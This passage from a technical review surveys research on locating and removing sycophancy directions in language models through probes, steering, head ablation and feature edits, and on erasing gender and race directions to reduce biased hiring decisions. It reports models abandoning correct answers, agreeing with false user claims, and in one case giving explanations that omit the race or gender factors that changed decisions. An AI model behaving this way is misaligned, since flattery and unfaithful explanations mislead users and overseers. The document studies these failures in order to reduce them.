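If all four are equally common, the difference of means for genuine agreement points along (a, t) and the one for sycophantic agreement along (a, −t). Their cosine is

(a² − t²) / (a² + t²).

The cosine is close to 1 when the model has barely registered correctness and falls to 0 when the correctness signal, t, is as strong as the other signal, a. A cosine of 0.07 requires t to be about 93% as large as a.

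This toy model also predicts selective steering, because steering along (a, −t) pushes the model towards both agreement and a wrong answer. Both pushes favour repeating a false claim, but they oppose each other when the user's claim is true. If the signals are equally strong, projecting out (a, −t) also leaves genuine agreement fully detectable. Erasing "sycophantic agreement" might therefore delete a mixture of two signals that the model uses for many other purposes.

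A result from Llama-3-8B fits this reading. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) computed an agree–disagree direction by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement. Sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different directions, but they had equal components along the agree–disagree direction, as (a, t) and (a, −t) do along the first axis. The different directions may partly reflect subject matter, because most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, such as tea or coffee, while the factual ones included the shape of the Earth.

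### Agreeing about facts and agreeing about opinions

Whether these two kinds of agreement share a direction depends on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) wrote conversations in which the assistant corrects a false claim or stays neutral about an opinion, and the user then objects. They let each model write the next reply and trained linear probes to detect whether the model had given in.

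The table shows the probes' AUROC, which is 0.50 for random guessing.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The difference-of-means directions for facts and opinions had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Projecting out one direction would therefore remove most of the other in Gemma but almost none of it in Llama. The sycophancy labels in the 13-model erasure benchmark record agreement with opinions, so using them to erase sycophancy from a model like Llama-3.1-8B may not affect agreement with false factual claims.

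Different forms of sycophancy may also share one main direction, with smaller differences around it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed Gemma-2 to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The three conditions shared one dominant direction and differed in directions with less variance. A linear probe told them apart perfectly from layer 14 onward, but it could have been detecting their different instructions. A probe still reached 96.7% without the instructions, when only the situation applied the pressure. The situations also differed, though, so this result does not establish three kinds of sycophancy either.

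### A capitulation signal that disappeared

Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that shows whether a model is about to give up a correct answer. They read the activations in every layer at the last token of the prompt, after the user's objection and before the model's second answer. They compared cases where the model switched to a wrong answer with cases where it kept the right one.

In a pilot on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 26 cases of each kind, scores along the difference of means separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.81. This may reflect overfitting, because the pilot used the same cases to fit and test the direction, and each activation has 1,536 numbers, about 30 for every case.

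Each activation h has a weight of 1/26 in its group's average. Its score along the difference of means therefore includes h·h/26 if the model switched and −h·h/26 if it did not. This separates the two groups' scores even if the labels are meaningless. The effect is strongest when activations have many dimensions and examples are few.

The validation protocol had four parts:

- **Whole questions held out.** Conversations about the same question share most of their text, so the researchers fitted each direction on other questions and tested it on every conversation about the one left out.
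- **Shuffled labels.** They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure. The threshold was the average of these scores plus two standard deviations.
- **A positive control.** They used the same procedure to detect whether a prompt contained an objection at all.
- **A preset bar.** Before running the test, they decided that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and had to exceed the shuffled threshold.

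Holding out whole questions lowered the pilot's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.53. The full test used 355 conversations with Qwen and 313 with Llama:

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on the fitting data | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Tested on held-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models failed. Qwen's score is slightly above the threshold set by the shuffled scores, but it is the highest score from 28 layers. The shuffled scores averaged 0.504, which suggests that they came from a single layer. The highest score from many layers is more likely to beat a single-layer threshold by chance.

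The method mostly compared different objections to the same question, so it could miss a signal of the model's overall uncertainty about a question. A comparison without matching objections by question gave 0.563 for Qwen and 0.583 for Llama, still far below the threshold.

The null result covers two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, one token position and one way of finding a direction. It does not rule out a signal in larger models, at other positions, in individual attention heads, or in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect. The positive control was easy because prompts with and without an objection differ in wording and length, so its perfect score shows only that the procedure can detect an obvious difference. Aamir and Bin Adil estimate that an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have clearly exceeded the shuffled thresholds, so they could have missed a weaker signal. Because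 no direction met their criterion, they did not test whether removing one changes behaviour.

### Readable in many places, steerable in few

An attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and draw information from different earlier tokens. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied the same switch from correct to incorrect answers in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Gemma, linear probes detected the switch with 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3% in the output of a feed-forward block. Among the attention heads, probes were highly accurate on only a few in the middle layers.

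Steering worked best in those heads. The table shows how many initially correct answers became incorrect after the user objected.

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Feed-forward blocks, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

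In Llama, random steering of the heads reduced switching slightly more than steering the residual stream along the probe's direction. So a nearly perfect probe can give a direction that changes behaviour no better than a random one. The comparison may somewhat favour the heads, since the researchers searched over both the number of heads and the steering strength.

The attention heads with the most accurate probes drew information mainly from the user's objection and the model's apology. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering these heads interrupts that flow, whereas the residual stream mixes the information with everything else the model is processing.

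### Where a stated opinion displaces the known answer

When a user names a wrong answer, the effect becomes visible in the model's later layers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice exam questions, with a random wrong answer stated as the user's belief. The models agreed with that answer 63.7% of the time on average. The paper also applied the output layer of Llama-3.1-8B to the model's intermediate activations, a technique called the logit lens, to see which answer scored highest at each layer.

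When the prompt contained no user opinion, the model developed a preference for the correct answer around layers 16 to 19 of 32. If the user gave an opinion, that preference never became strong, and the model began to favor the user's answer around layer 19. "Override" is therefore slightly misleading, because the opinion prevented a strong preference for the correct answer from forming.

Wang and colleagues also reduced sycophancy by copying an activation from the run without an opinion into the run with one, replacing the original. But they did this in Llama's last layer, whose activation directly produces the answer, so the replacement would change the answer wherever in the model the sycophancy originated.

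Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found an earlier stage by making such replacements layer by layer. As a control, they stated no opinion and swapped the letters of two answer options, which changes the correct letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacements began to undo the effect of an opinion around layer 12, but the effect of swapped letters only from layer 17. So information about the opinion reaches the last token before the model retrieves an answer.

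A small set of early attention heads carries this information. Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same both when the user described an answer without naming it and when the user proposed a wrong answer only after the model had answered correctly. Only four stayed the same when the user merely expressed doubt. Several of the heads specific to doubt encoded the model's original correct answer, which suggests they suppress it.

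### Components with other jobs

The attention heads involved in sycophancy may also help a model recognise errors. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranked heads by how much their output differed between wrong and correct user opinions, and again between false and true statements. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts.

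Pandey's "sycophancy direction" is the difference in activations between prompts where the user's opinion is wrong and prompts where it is correct. It behaves like a signal that the user is wrong, and projecting it out made models more sycophantic. Agreement on contested opinions used some of the same attention heads, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to this one (cosine between −0.14 and 0.14), so two behaviours can share components without sharing a direction.

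Sycophancy also overlaps with useful behaviour. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used examples of factual sycophancy to select 1,000 weights in each of two models and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers selected weights using only reliable sources, about a third matched the original set, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. They found no consistent evidence that excessively positive feedback or validation relied on the same mechanism.

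### Which findings conflict?

Most of the disagreement comes from different comparisons:

| Study | What the comparison separates | When the activation is read |
|---|---|---|
| Baez and colleagues | Giving in from holding firm | After the reply |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Giving in from holding firm | Before the reply |
| Chen and colleagues | A stated opinion from none | Before the reply |
| Pandey | A wrong user opinion from a correct one | Before the reply |

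The result of Chen and colleagues is compatible with the null result, because their comparison resembles that study's positive control, which detected perfectly whether an objection was present. A model can represent what the user said without yet representing whether it will give in.

Baez and colleagues do not contradict the null either. Their probes were applied after the reply, when the text may already contain "You're right", so they could detect capitulation from what the model had just written. Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues describe two stages of one process, in which an opinion arrives and then affects the answer.

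Genadi and colleagues found that the sycophancy and truthfulness directions in attention heads had an average cosine of −0.22 and shared about a third of their top heads. This may not contradict the larger overlap Pandey found, because Genadi's labels mark whether the model gave in, while Pandey's mark whether the user was wrong.

The difference between Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B is harder to dismiss, because Baez and colleagues used the same method on both. The models may represent agreement differently, so we cannot assume that the number of directions found in one model holds for another.

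The biggest remaining discrepancy is between the 99.6% probe accuracy in Gemma-3-4B and the null result in the two smaller models. Both studies looked for the same behaviour using the same objection, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The labelled examples from Genadi and colleagues include the model's second answer, often with an apology. If their probes read activations after that apology, the results don't conflict. Applying the held-out-question protocol to Gemma-3-4B's activations just before its second answer would settle whether the larger model represents its capitulation in advance.

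## Does removing a sycophancy direction make a model less sycophantic?

Subtracting a sycophancy direction can make a model agree with its users far less often, but it can also make the model less likely to agree with true statements. More selective edits exist, but they have also reduced accuracy somewhat. Few studies test whether an edited model still accepts a correct claim or correction from a user, so part of the reported improvement may be a general tendency to disagree.

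### Asking about both sides of a topic

If a model agrees with a user that cats are better than dogs, it may be going along with the user or it may favour cats anyway. Dual-stance evaluation, which Buchan introduced, separates these cases. The user states opposite positions in two separate conversations and asks for a yes or no in each. A model that agrees both times is going along with the user.

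Buchan tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 25 topics, from matters of taste to settled facts, and sampled 20 answers for each position. The prompt asked the model to answer like a friend in a casual conversation. On seven topics, including tea versus coffee and summer versus winter, the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. It agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies, but usually disagreed when the user preferred movies. A test of only the first position would have wrongly counted that agreement as sycophancy.

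While the model wrote, Buchan shifted its layer-8 activations along the agree–disagree direction, away from agreement, by a fixed amount equal to twice the difference between the two averages. Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%, from a baseline of 96%. (A breakdown by category in the same paper gives 20%.) A test that used only false statements would not have shown this second drop, because the model almost never agreed with those even before the edit.

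A weaker edit did not avoid the problem. At half the strength, agreement was 33% on the sycophantic topics and 78% on true statements, compared with 9% and 72% at full strength. At double strength, fewer than 68% of the answers were valid. On Mistral-7B, the same method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

### Why the direction could not tell the two apart

The activations differed between sycophantic and factual agreement. Buchan compared the main directions in which each group varied, using a score that is 1 for identical sets of directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The score was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. But the steering vector came from all cases of agreement pooled, so it captured what they had in common.

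In the earlier toy model, genuine and sycophantic agreement differ only in the sign of t. Averaging over both gives (a, 0) for agreement and (−a, 0) for disagreement, so the steering vector lies along the first axis. Subtracting it moves both kinds of agreement equally and leaves t unchanged. Projecting it out would do the same.

The unequal effects must therefore arise later in the model's processing. Buchan suggests that factual answers may withstand the disturbance better as the model generates text, or that a few attention heads hold the distinction and the residual stream dilutes it. More simply, the model may already have been closer to answering no on matters of taste. Agreement rates near 100% cannot rule this out, because a model that answers yes in 20 trials out of 20 might have a 95% or a 99.99% chance of doing so each time, and a 99.99% chance takes a much larger change to reverse.

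One of the paper's results fits this explanation. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the two agreement rates, which is high only if the model agrees with both sides. This lower rate predicted how much the subtraction would reduce agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Buchan acknowledges that the rate may measure how shallow the model's agreement is rather than sycophancy.

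### Measuring the influence of a stated belief

A model that agrees with a user might have given the same answer anyway, so agreement alone does not show that the user influenced it. In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each question with a version that leaves out the user's opinion. They built 8,234 such pairs from the question sets of Ethan Perez and colleagues. The answer matching the user's belief appeared equally often under each answer letter, so a model could not seem sycophantic just by favouring one letter.

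Let s be the model's score for the answer that matches the belief minus its score for the other answer, before it converts scores into probabilities. The belief push is

s(question with the belief) − s(question without it).

If s is 2 with the belief and −1 without it, the push is 3. If s is 2 both times, the model agrees with the user but the push is zero. A negative push means stating a belief makes the model less likely to choose the matching answer. The target is zero, so a model does not score better by contradicting its users.

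The three models in the study are mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward blocks are divided into many smaller networks called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token. To decide where to edit, Hassani and colleagues swapped activations between paired prompts and looked for components where the swap changed the answer. They found a few attention heads, experts and whole blocks, all in the upper half of each model. For each component, they calculated d, its average output with a stated belief minus its average output without one, keeping the supplied answer the same.

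### Fixed and proportional subtraction

Hassani and colleagues then compared two edits to a component's output o, both at the last token before the answer:

fixed subtraction: o − c d

conditional subtraction: o − c (u·o) u

Here u is the unit vector along d, and c is the strength. Conditional subtraction with c = 1 is projection. A larger c reverses the sign of the component along u.

Projection closes the gap between the two versions of a question, but fixed subtraction moves both versions by the same amount, so the gap remains. If the later layers were linear, fixed subtraction would not change the belief push. It can work only to the extent that later layers respond differently to that shift in the two versions.

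The researchers also trained a gate, a small function that sets how much of d to subtract from each activation. They trained it to keep the belief push low, leave answers to questions without a belief unchanged, and preserve the model's knowledge.

The table shows how much of the belief push each edit removed. The other columns give the edited model's score as a percentage of its original score on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge and exam questions) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

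| Model | Edit | Push removed | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Fixed subtraction | 42% | 72% | 92% | 101% |
| OLMoE | Conditional subtraction | 77% | 100% | 86% | 102% |
| OLMoE | Learned gate | 90% | 115% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Fixed subtraction | 31% | 65% | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Conditional subtraction | 87% | 92% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Learned gate | 63% | 111% | 85% | 96% |
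| Granite | Fixed subtraction | 38% | 75% | 99% | 93% |
| Granite | Conditional subtraction | 60% | 103% | 80% | 66% |
| Granite | Learned gate | 32% | 115% | 89% | 96% |

Conditional subtraction removed more of the push than fixed subtraction in all three models, and did much less damage to mathematical performance. But it lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 14% to 20%, compared with 1% to 8% for fixed subtraction. It also lowered Granite's TruthfulQA score by a third.

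Hassani and colleagues say conditional subtraction works better because it hardly changes activations that do not carry the belief. Given the MMLU losses, this seems only partly true. MMLU questions contain no stated belief, so the edited activations must often have had a sizeable component along u without one. Measuring that component relative to its average on prompts without a stated belief, much as LEACE measures relative to the overall average, might reduce the loss.

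The percentages also make the losses look smaller than they are. Guessing gives 25% on a four-option test such as MMLU, so a model that fell from 50% to guessing would still keep half of its score. The GSM8K results come from the scores of answer options at a single token, so they do not show whether the edited models can write out a solution. The researchers suggest chance, low starting scores or the selection of settings as possible causes of scores above 100%, which they do not interpret as better reasoning.

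They also tried changing which experts the router selects, without editing any outputs. This removed 23% to 41% of the push and reduced GSM8K scores to 68% to 85% of their original values. They found no experts specific to sycophancy in Qwen1.5-MoE, yet conditional subtraction worked best there. What the components compute therefore seems to matter more than which experts are active.

Editing in proportion to the signal would not have solved Buchan's problem, because sycophantic and factual agreement had the same component along the edited direction. The direction in the mixture-of-experts study separates prompts that state a belief from prompts that don't, but nothing in how it was constructed distinguishes true beliefs from false ones.

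### Silencing the heads that carry an opinion

Chen and colleagues zeroed the outputs of early attention heads that bring the user's opinion to the last token before the model retrieves an answer. They used questions that the model answered correctly without an opinion but incorrectly when the user named a particular wrong answer, so accuracy started at 100% without the opinion and 0% with it.

The table shows the largest effects of silencing any single head, in percentage points. The gain and the loss may come from different heads.

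| Model | Gain in accuracy with a wrong opinion | Loss of accuracy without an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.8 | 5.3 |

In Llama, disabling a small set of these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and hardly affected accuracy on prompts that contained no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

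Silencing a head removes everything it does. To isolate the part that depends on the user's opinion, Chen and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from a run in which the user gave no opinion. Replacing four heads in Llama reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Replacing ten in Mistral reduced them to 18.6%, and replacing twenty in Gemma reduced them to 13.1%. These results show how much of the effect passes through these heads, but the method is not a practical remedy, because anyone who can run the model without the opinion can use that answer instead.

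The heads seem to carry a pointer to the answer the user named, not the answer itself. Transplanting a head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as transplanting the output of a later head that retrieves the answer. Most of the strongest heads were already among the strongest in Llama-3.1-8B before it was trained to follow instructions, although their average effect more than doubled afterwards. The heads probably have uses other than producing sycophancy.

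One such use could be to consider what the user says when the user is right. All the user opinions in this experiment were wrong, so an edit that made the model ignore users completely would also have scored well. This is a plausible concern, because the models that Shapira and colleagues edited to be less sycophantic also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. The choice of attention heads also matters, since Gemma-2-2B became more sycophantic when Pandey silenced heads used for both sycophancy and detecting false statements.

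### Removing individual features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, used one with 65,536 features to edit layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They had a model rewrite each neutral answer into three increasingly sycophantic versions and three increasingly dismissive ones, rather than comparing only sycophantic and neutral answers. They kept the features whose average activation never fell from one step to the next in either direction.

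One of the two edits set the sycophancy features to zero, which removes each feature's contribution in proportion to how active it is, much as projection does. The other subtracted a fixed amount from each feature. A judge model checked 50 answers for three behaviours: validating the user, giving indirect advice and accepting the user's framing. The score is the share of these behaviours present, so a lower score means less sycophancy.

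| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anti-sycophancy instructions, two versions | 0.33 and 0.37 |
| Steering with a single "persona" vector | 0.43 |
| Features found without the graded rewrites | 0.45 and 0.47 |
| Graded features, fixed subtraction, five versions | 0.37 to 0.42 |
| Graded features, set to zero, five versions | 0.33 to 0.48 |

The best feature edit matched the best instruction, but it was the best of ten versions. Its lead over the persona vector is only about twice the standard error, given 50 answers and the reported spread. The comparison also lacks a score for the unedited model, so we cannot tell how much any method reduced sycophancy. In the paper's example of a successful edit, the edited model answers C to a question with two options, A and B.

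These features mainly track praise. Their total activation had a correlation of 0.75 with overt flattery, but only 0.03 with conforming to the user's beliefs and 0.03 with failing to correct false assumptions. This is probably because the rewrites reached maximum flattery at the first step and later addressed users with titles such as "Supreme Being". If agreement and praise have separate directions, as the earlier evidence suggests, removing these features may do little to reduce agreement with false claims.

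Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, edited features less obviously connected to sycophancy. They looked for features that differ between text addressed to someone and text addressed to nobody, then added the direction for text addressed to nobody. They limited the strength of the edit so that MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 5%. In two instruction-tuned models, the edit lowered a measure of how much the model validates people who describe their own bad behaviour, from 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.41 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.50 to between 0.25 and 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B.

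The effect on factual answers was smaller. The share of correct answers that Gemma gave up when challenged fell from 75% to 73–74%, and Llama's fell from 72% to 67–71%. The edits had no consistent effect on versions of the models without instruction tuning.

### Is it better than instructing the model?

In Buchan's experiment, changing the prompt worked better than the edit. Removing the request to answer like a friend reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics from 93% to 5%, and asking for an expert's honest assessment reduced it to 2%. Under the neutral prompt, the unedited model agreed with every true statement, but the edit at half strength reduced this to 70%.

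Hassani and colleagues found, by contrast, that instructing the models to be objective increased the belief push by 29% in OLMoE, 8% in Qwen1.5-MoE and 24% in Granite.

Buchan removed a request that had invited the model to agree, whereas Hassani and colleagues left the user's opinion in place and added an instruction to resist it. In the feature study, instructions did as well as the best edit, but they targeted indirectness and validation more than wrong answers. These results do not show whether instructions or edits work better in general, so a developer would have to compare them on the same model and the same kind of sycophancy.

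### Do these tests reward disagreement?

A model that always disagreed with users would pass any test that measures only how often it agrees with them. This is a realistic concern because Llama-3-8B-Instruct became less fluent and sometimes contrarian when *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) steered it strongly away from sycophancy.

The largest reduction in sycophancy may reflect a misleading score. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-option exam questions in which invented experts endorsed a wrong answer. Each question appeared three times, once for each wrong answer. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations and rescaling them to their original length reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's agreement with the experts from 96.1% to 25.1%.

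A model that ignored the experts and answered correctly with probability a would still match their answer by accident

(1 − a)/3

of the time. For a model with 60% accuracy, this is 13%. A rate of 25% would mean 25% accuracy, the same as guessing. The best results for four of the five models were between 24.3% and 25.3%. Three combinations of model and prompt, from two different models, ended at exactly 24.3%. This is what would happen if the edited models always chose the same letter and that letter was correct for 27% of the questions.

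The paper does not report accuracy after the edit, so it does not rule out this explanation. The sign of the edit is also puzzling, because the formula as written adds the direction created by the words that most influenced the sycophantic answers, and removing their influence should require subtracting it. In a similar experiment, Shapira and colleagues used a separate set of questions to choose the sign and strength, and evaluated the edit on prompts with and without the user's suggestion.

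To meet the objection, a test should ask each question without an opinion, with a wrong opinion and with a correct one. The answers without an opinion show what the model would have chosen on its own, and the answers after a correct opinion show whether it now disagrees with users even when they are right. In longer conversations, the test should count useful corrections, where the model switches from an incorrect answer to a correct one, separately from switches in the other direction, as Genadi and colleagues do. It should also report accuracy and the share of invalid answers, so that guessing does not count as resistance to the user's opinion.

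None of the main studies meets all of these conditions:

| Study | Same question without an opinion | Cases where the user is right | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchan | No | Yes | Only on the statements tested |
| Hassani and colleagues | Yes | Not separately | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, on the same questions |
| Bohacek and colleagues | No | Not separately | Not reported |
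| Nguyen and colleagues | No | No | Not reported |

In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), Aamir and Bin Adil reused vectors that other researchers had built to make a model act as a sceptic or a judge. They report that steering with these vectors achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy from a vector built specifically for that purpose, and preserved accuracy when the user was correct. The role vectors were largely independent of the sycophancy direction, so a model can become less sycophantic without an edit that removes that direction.

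## Does removing gender directions reduce biased decisions?

Removing gender directions reduced biased decisions in the most realistic hiring test so far. When Karvonen and Marks edited gender and race directions in four open models, the largest gender gap in interview rates fell from 6.8 to 2.4 percentage points, and the largest race gap fell from 11.6 to 0.6. They did not test whether gender could still be read from the models' internal representations after the edit, but the formula they used suggests that it usually could.

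### An early warning from word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied fixed word vectors, each with 300 numbers learned from Google News articles. Arithmetic on these vectors completed the title's analogy with "homemaker". The researchers took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and found the main direction along which the pairs differed. They set the component along this direction to zero for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", but left words such as "queen" unchanged. They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both.

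The neutral words no longer had any gender bias as measured by their component along that direction. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined the 1,000 words that had been most strongly associated with either gender, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm given no gender labels still separated them into the original two groups with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. "Nurse" was now as close to "he" as to "she", but still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

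This was an early sign that erasure could be partial. The original test of success used the same direction that the edit had removed, but most of what made two stereotyped words similar lay in other directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed indirect associations, such as "receptionist" being closer to "softball" than to "football", but they did not measure how much of this association remained after the edit. Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could still learn to favour men from stereotypical words after the gender direction was removed.

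### Bias that returns in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés for information technology jobs, varying the names and pronouns in each to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. One instruction explicitly prohibited both favouring historically disadvantaged groups and discriminating against them.

With short prompts, the average gaps in interview rates were below 2 points in the four open models. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of women and Black candidates.

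The 12-point gap was for race, and gender gaps were usually smaller. But when GPT-4o had to explain its reasoning and be highly selective, it favoured women by an average of 7.8 points and Black candidates by 4.6. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

Other audits also find that gender gaps in recent models favour women. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found that models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, while models without that training showed only small differences. But *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas models from 2024 onward favoured women or showed no gap. One advantage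 of setting everyone's gender component to the same value is that it doesn't require knowing which group the model favours.

### Moving gender to the midpoint

The edit is called affine concept editing, and Thomas Marshall and colleagues had developed it for refusal. If u is the unit vector for gender, it changes an activation h to

h′ = h − (u·h − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the average components of the two groups:

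b = ½(u·μ_women + u·μ_men).

Karvonen and Marks did the same for race. They found the directions using a separate set of short, model-written decision scenarios, not the résumés. For each direction, they took the difference of means, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1.

Suppose the average activation is (8, 5) for women and (2, 1) for men, and the coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 1. Dividing the difference, (6, 4), by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), and scaling that to unit length gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The average component along u is 8.8 for women and 2.0 for men, so the midpoint is 5.4.

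| Activation | Component along u | After setting it to zero | After setting it to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's average, (8, 5) | 8.8 | (2.72, −2.04) | (5.96, 2.28) |
| Men's average, (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | (4.04, 3.72) |

Both edits remove the difference between the groups along u. Setting the component to zero also removes the groups' shared average of 5.4, which is unrelated to gender and which later layers may depend on. This may be why zeroing disabled the Gemma-3 models but worked on Gemma-2-27B and Mistral Small 24B. Karvonen and Marks point out that Gemma-3's activations are exceptionally large, which would make the shared average large too.

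### Results for gender and race

The table shows the gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, when the prompt described a job at Meta. Positive gaps favour women or Black candidates, and negative gaps favour men or White candidates.

| Model | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | Race gap before | Race gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.3 | −0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
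| Gemma-3-12B | 2.6 | 0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.8 | 2.4 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

Karvonen and Marks describe the remaining bias as typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. This description fits race better than gender, since the edit removed nearly all of Mistral's race gap but only about two thirds of its gender gap. In a second test, with a job at General Motors and an instruction to be selective, the edit reduced gender gaps of 1.6 to 3.5 points to at most 1.0, and race gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to at most 0.6.

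Averaging over the instructions also hides some larger gaps. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3-12B favoured women by 5.4 points, more than before the edit. With another, it favoured men by 3.2 points. Gaps in opposite directions offset each other, so the average is only 0.7 points. The average size of the gaps, regardless of direction, fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points. Some of this may be chance, because 5.4 points is a net difference of 12 applications out of 222. Still, the evidence that the edit reduced gender bias in this model is weak for the Meta prompts.

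The edit used directions learned from explicit signals of race, but it also reduced bias when a résumé gave no name and indicated race only through a college. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to the résumés, using two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly White ones, Georgetown and Emory. The unedited models favoured the Black colleges by 2.3 to 7.6 points. After the edit, the gaps were at most 2.1 points, although Gemma-3-12B now favoured the White colleges.

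There was no such test for gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) suggests how to design one. It asks models to guess a candidate's gender and ethnicity from the hobbies, volunteering, activities and languages in anonymised résumés, and removes one kind of clue at a time. Running such résumés through an edited model would show whether it still treats men and women differently when only their hobbies indicate their gender.

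### Losses in knowledge and changes in leniency

The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma-2-27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3-27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3-12B.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With the short prompts, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 percentage points. With the Meta prompts, Gemma-3-12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Correcting bias cannot fully explain these shifts, although Karvonen and Marks consider it the main cause. With one instruction, Gemma-3-12B had favoured Black candidates before the edit, yet their acceptance rate rose from 56% to 73%. Removing an advantage should not raise the rate of the group that had it, so the edit also made the model more lenient towards everyone. An employer would need to readjust the acceptance threshold after applying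 the edit.

### Why another study found a smaller effect

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, reduced racial bias by roughly half. They did not study gender, but their method is a useful comparison. They tested Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B on invented applicants for university places and jobs, whose names suggested one of four racial groups.

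They looked for a set of directions such that copying an activation's components along them from one applicant to another would change the model's decision in the same way as swapping the names would. In Gemma, 500 of the 2,048 dimensions worked best. They then replaced each applicant's components along these directions with the average over all races. Unlike Karvonen and Marks, they edited only one layer, at the last token.

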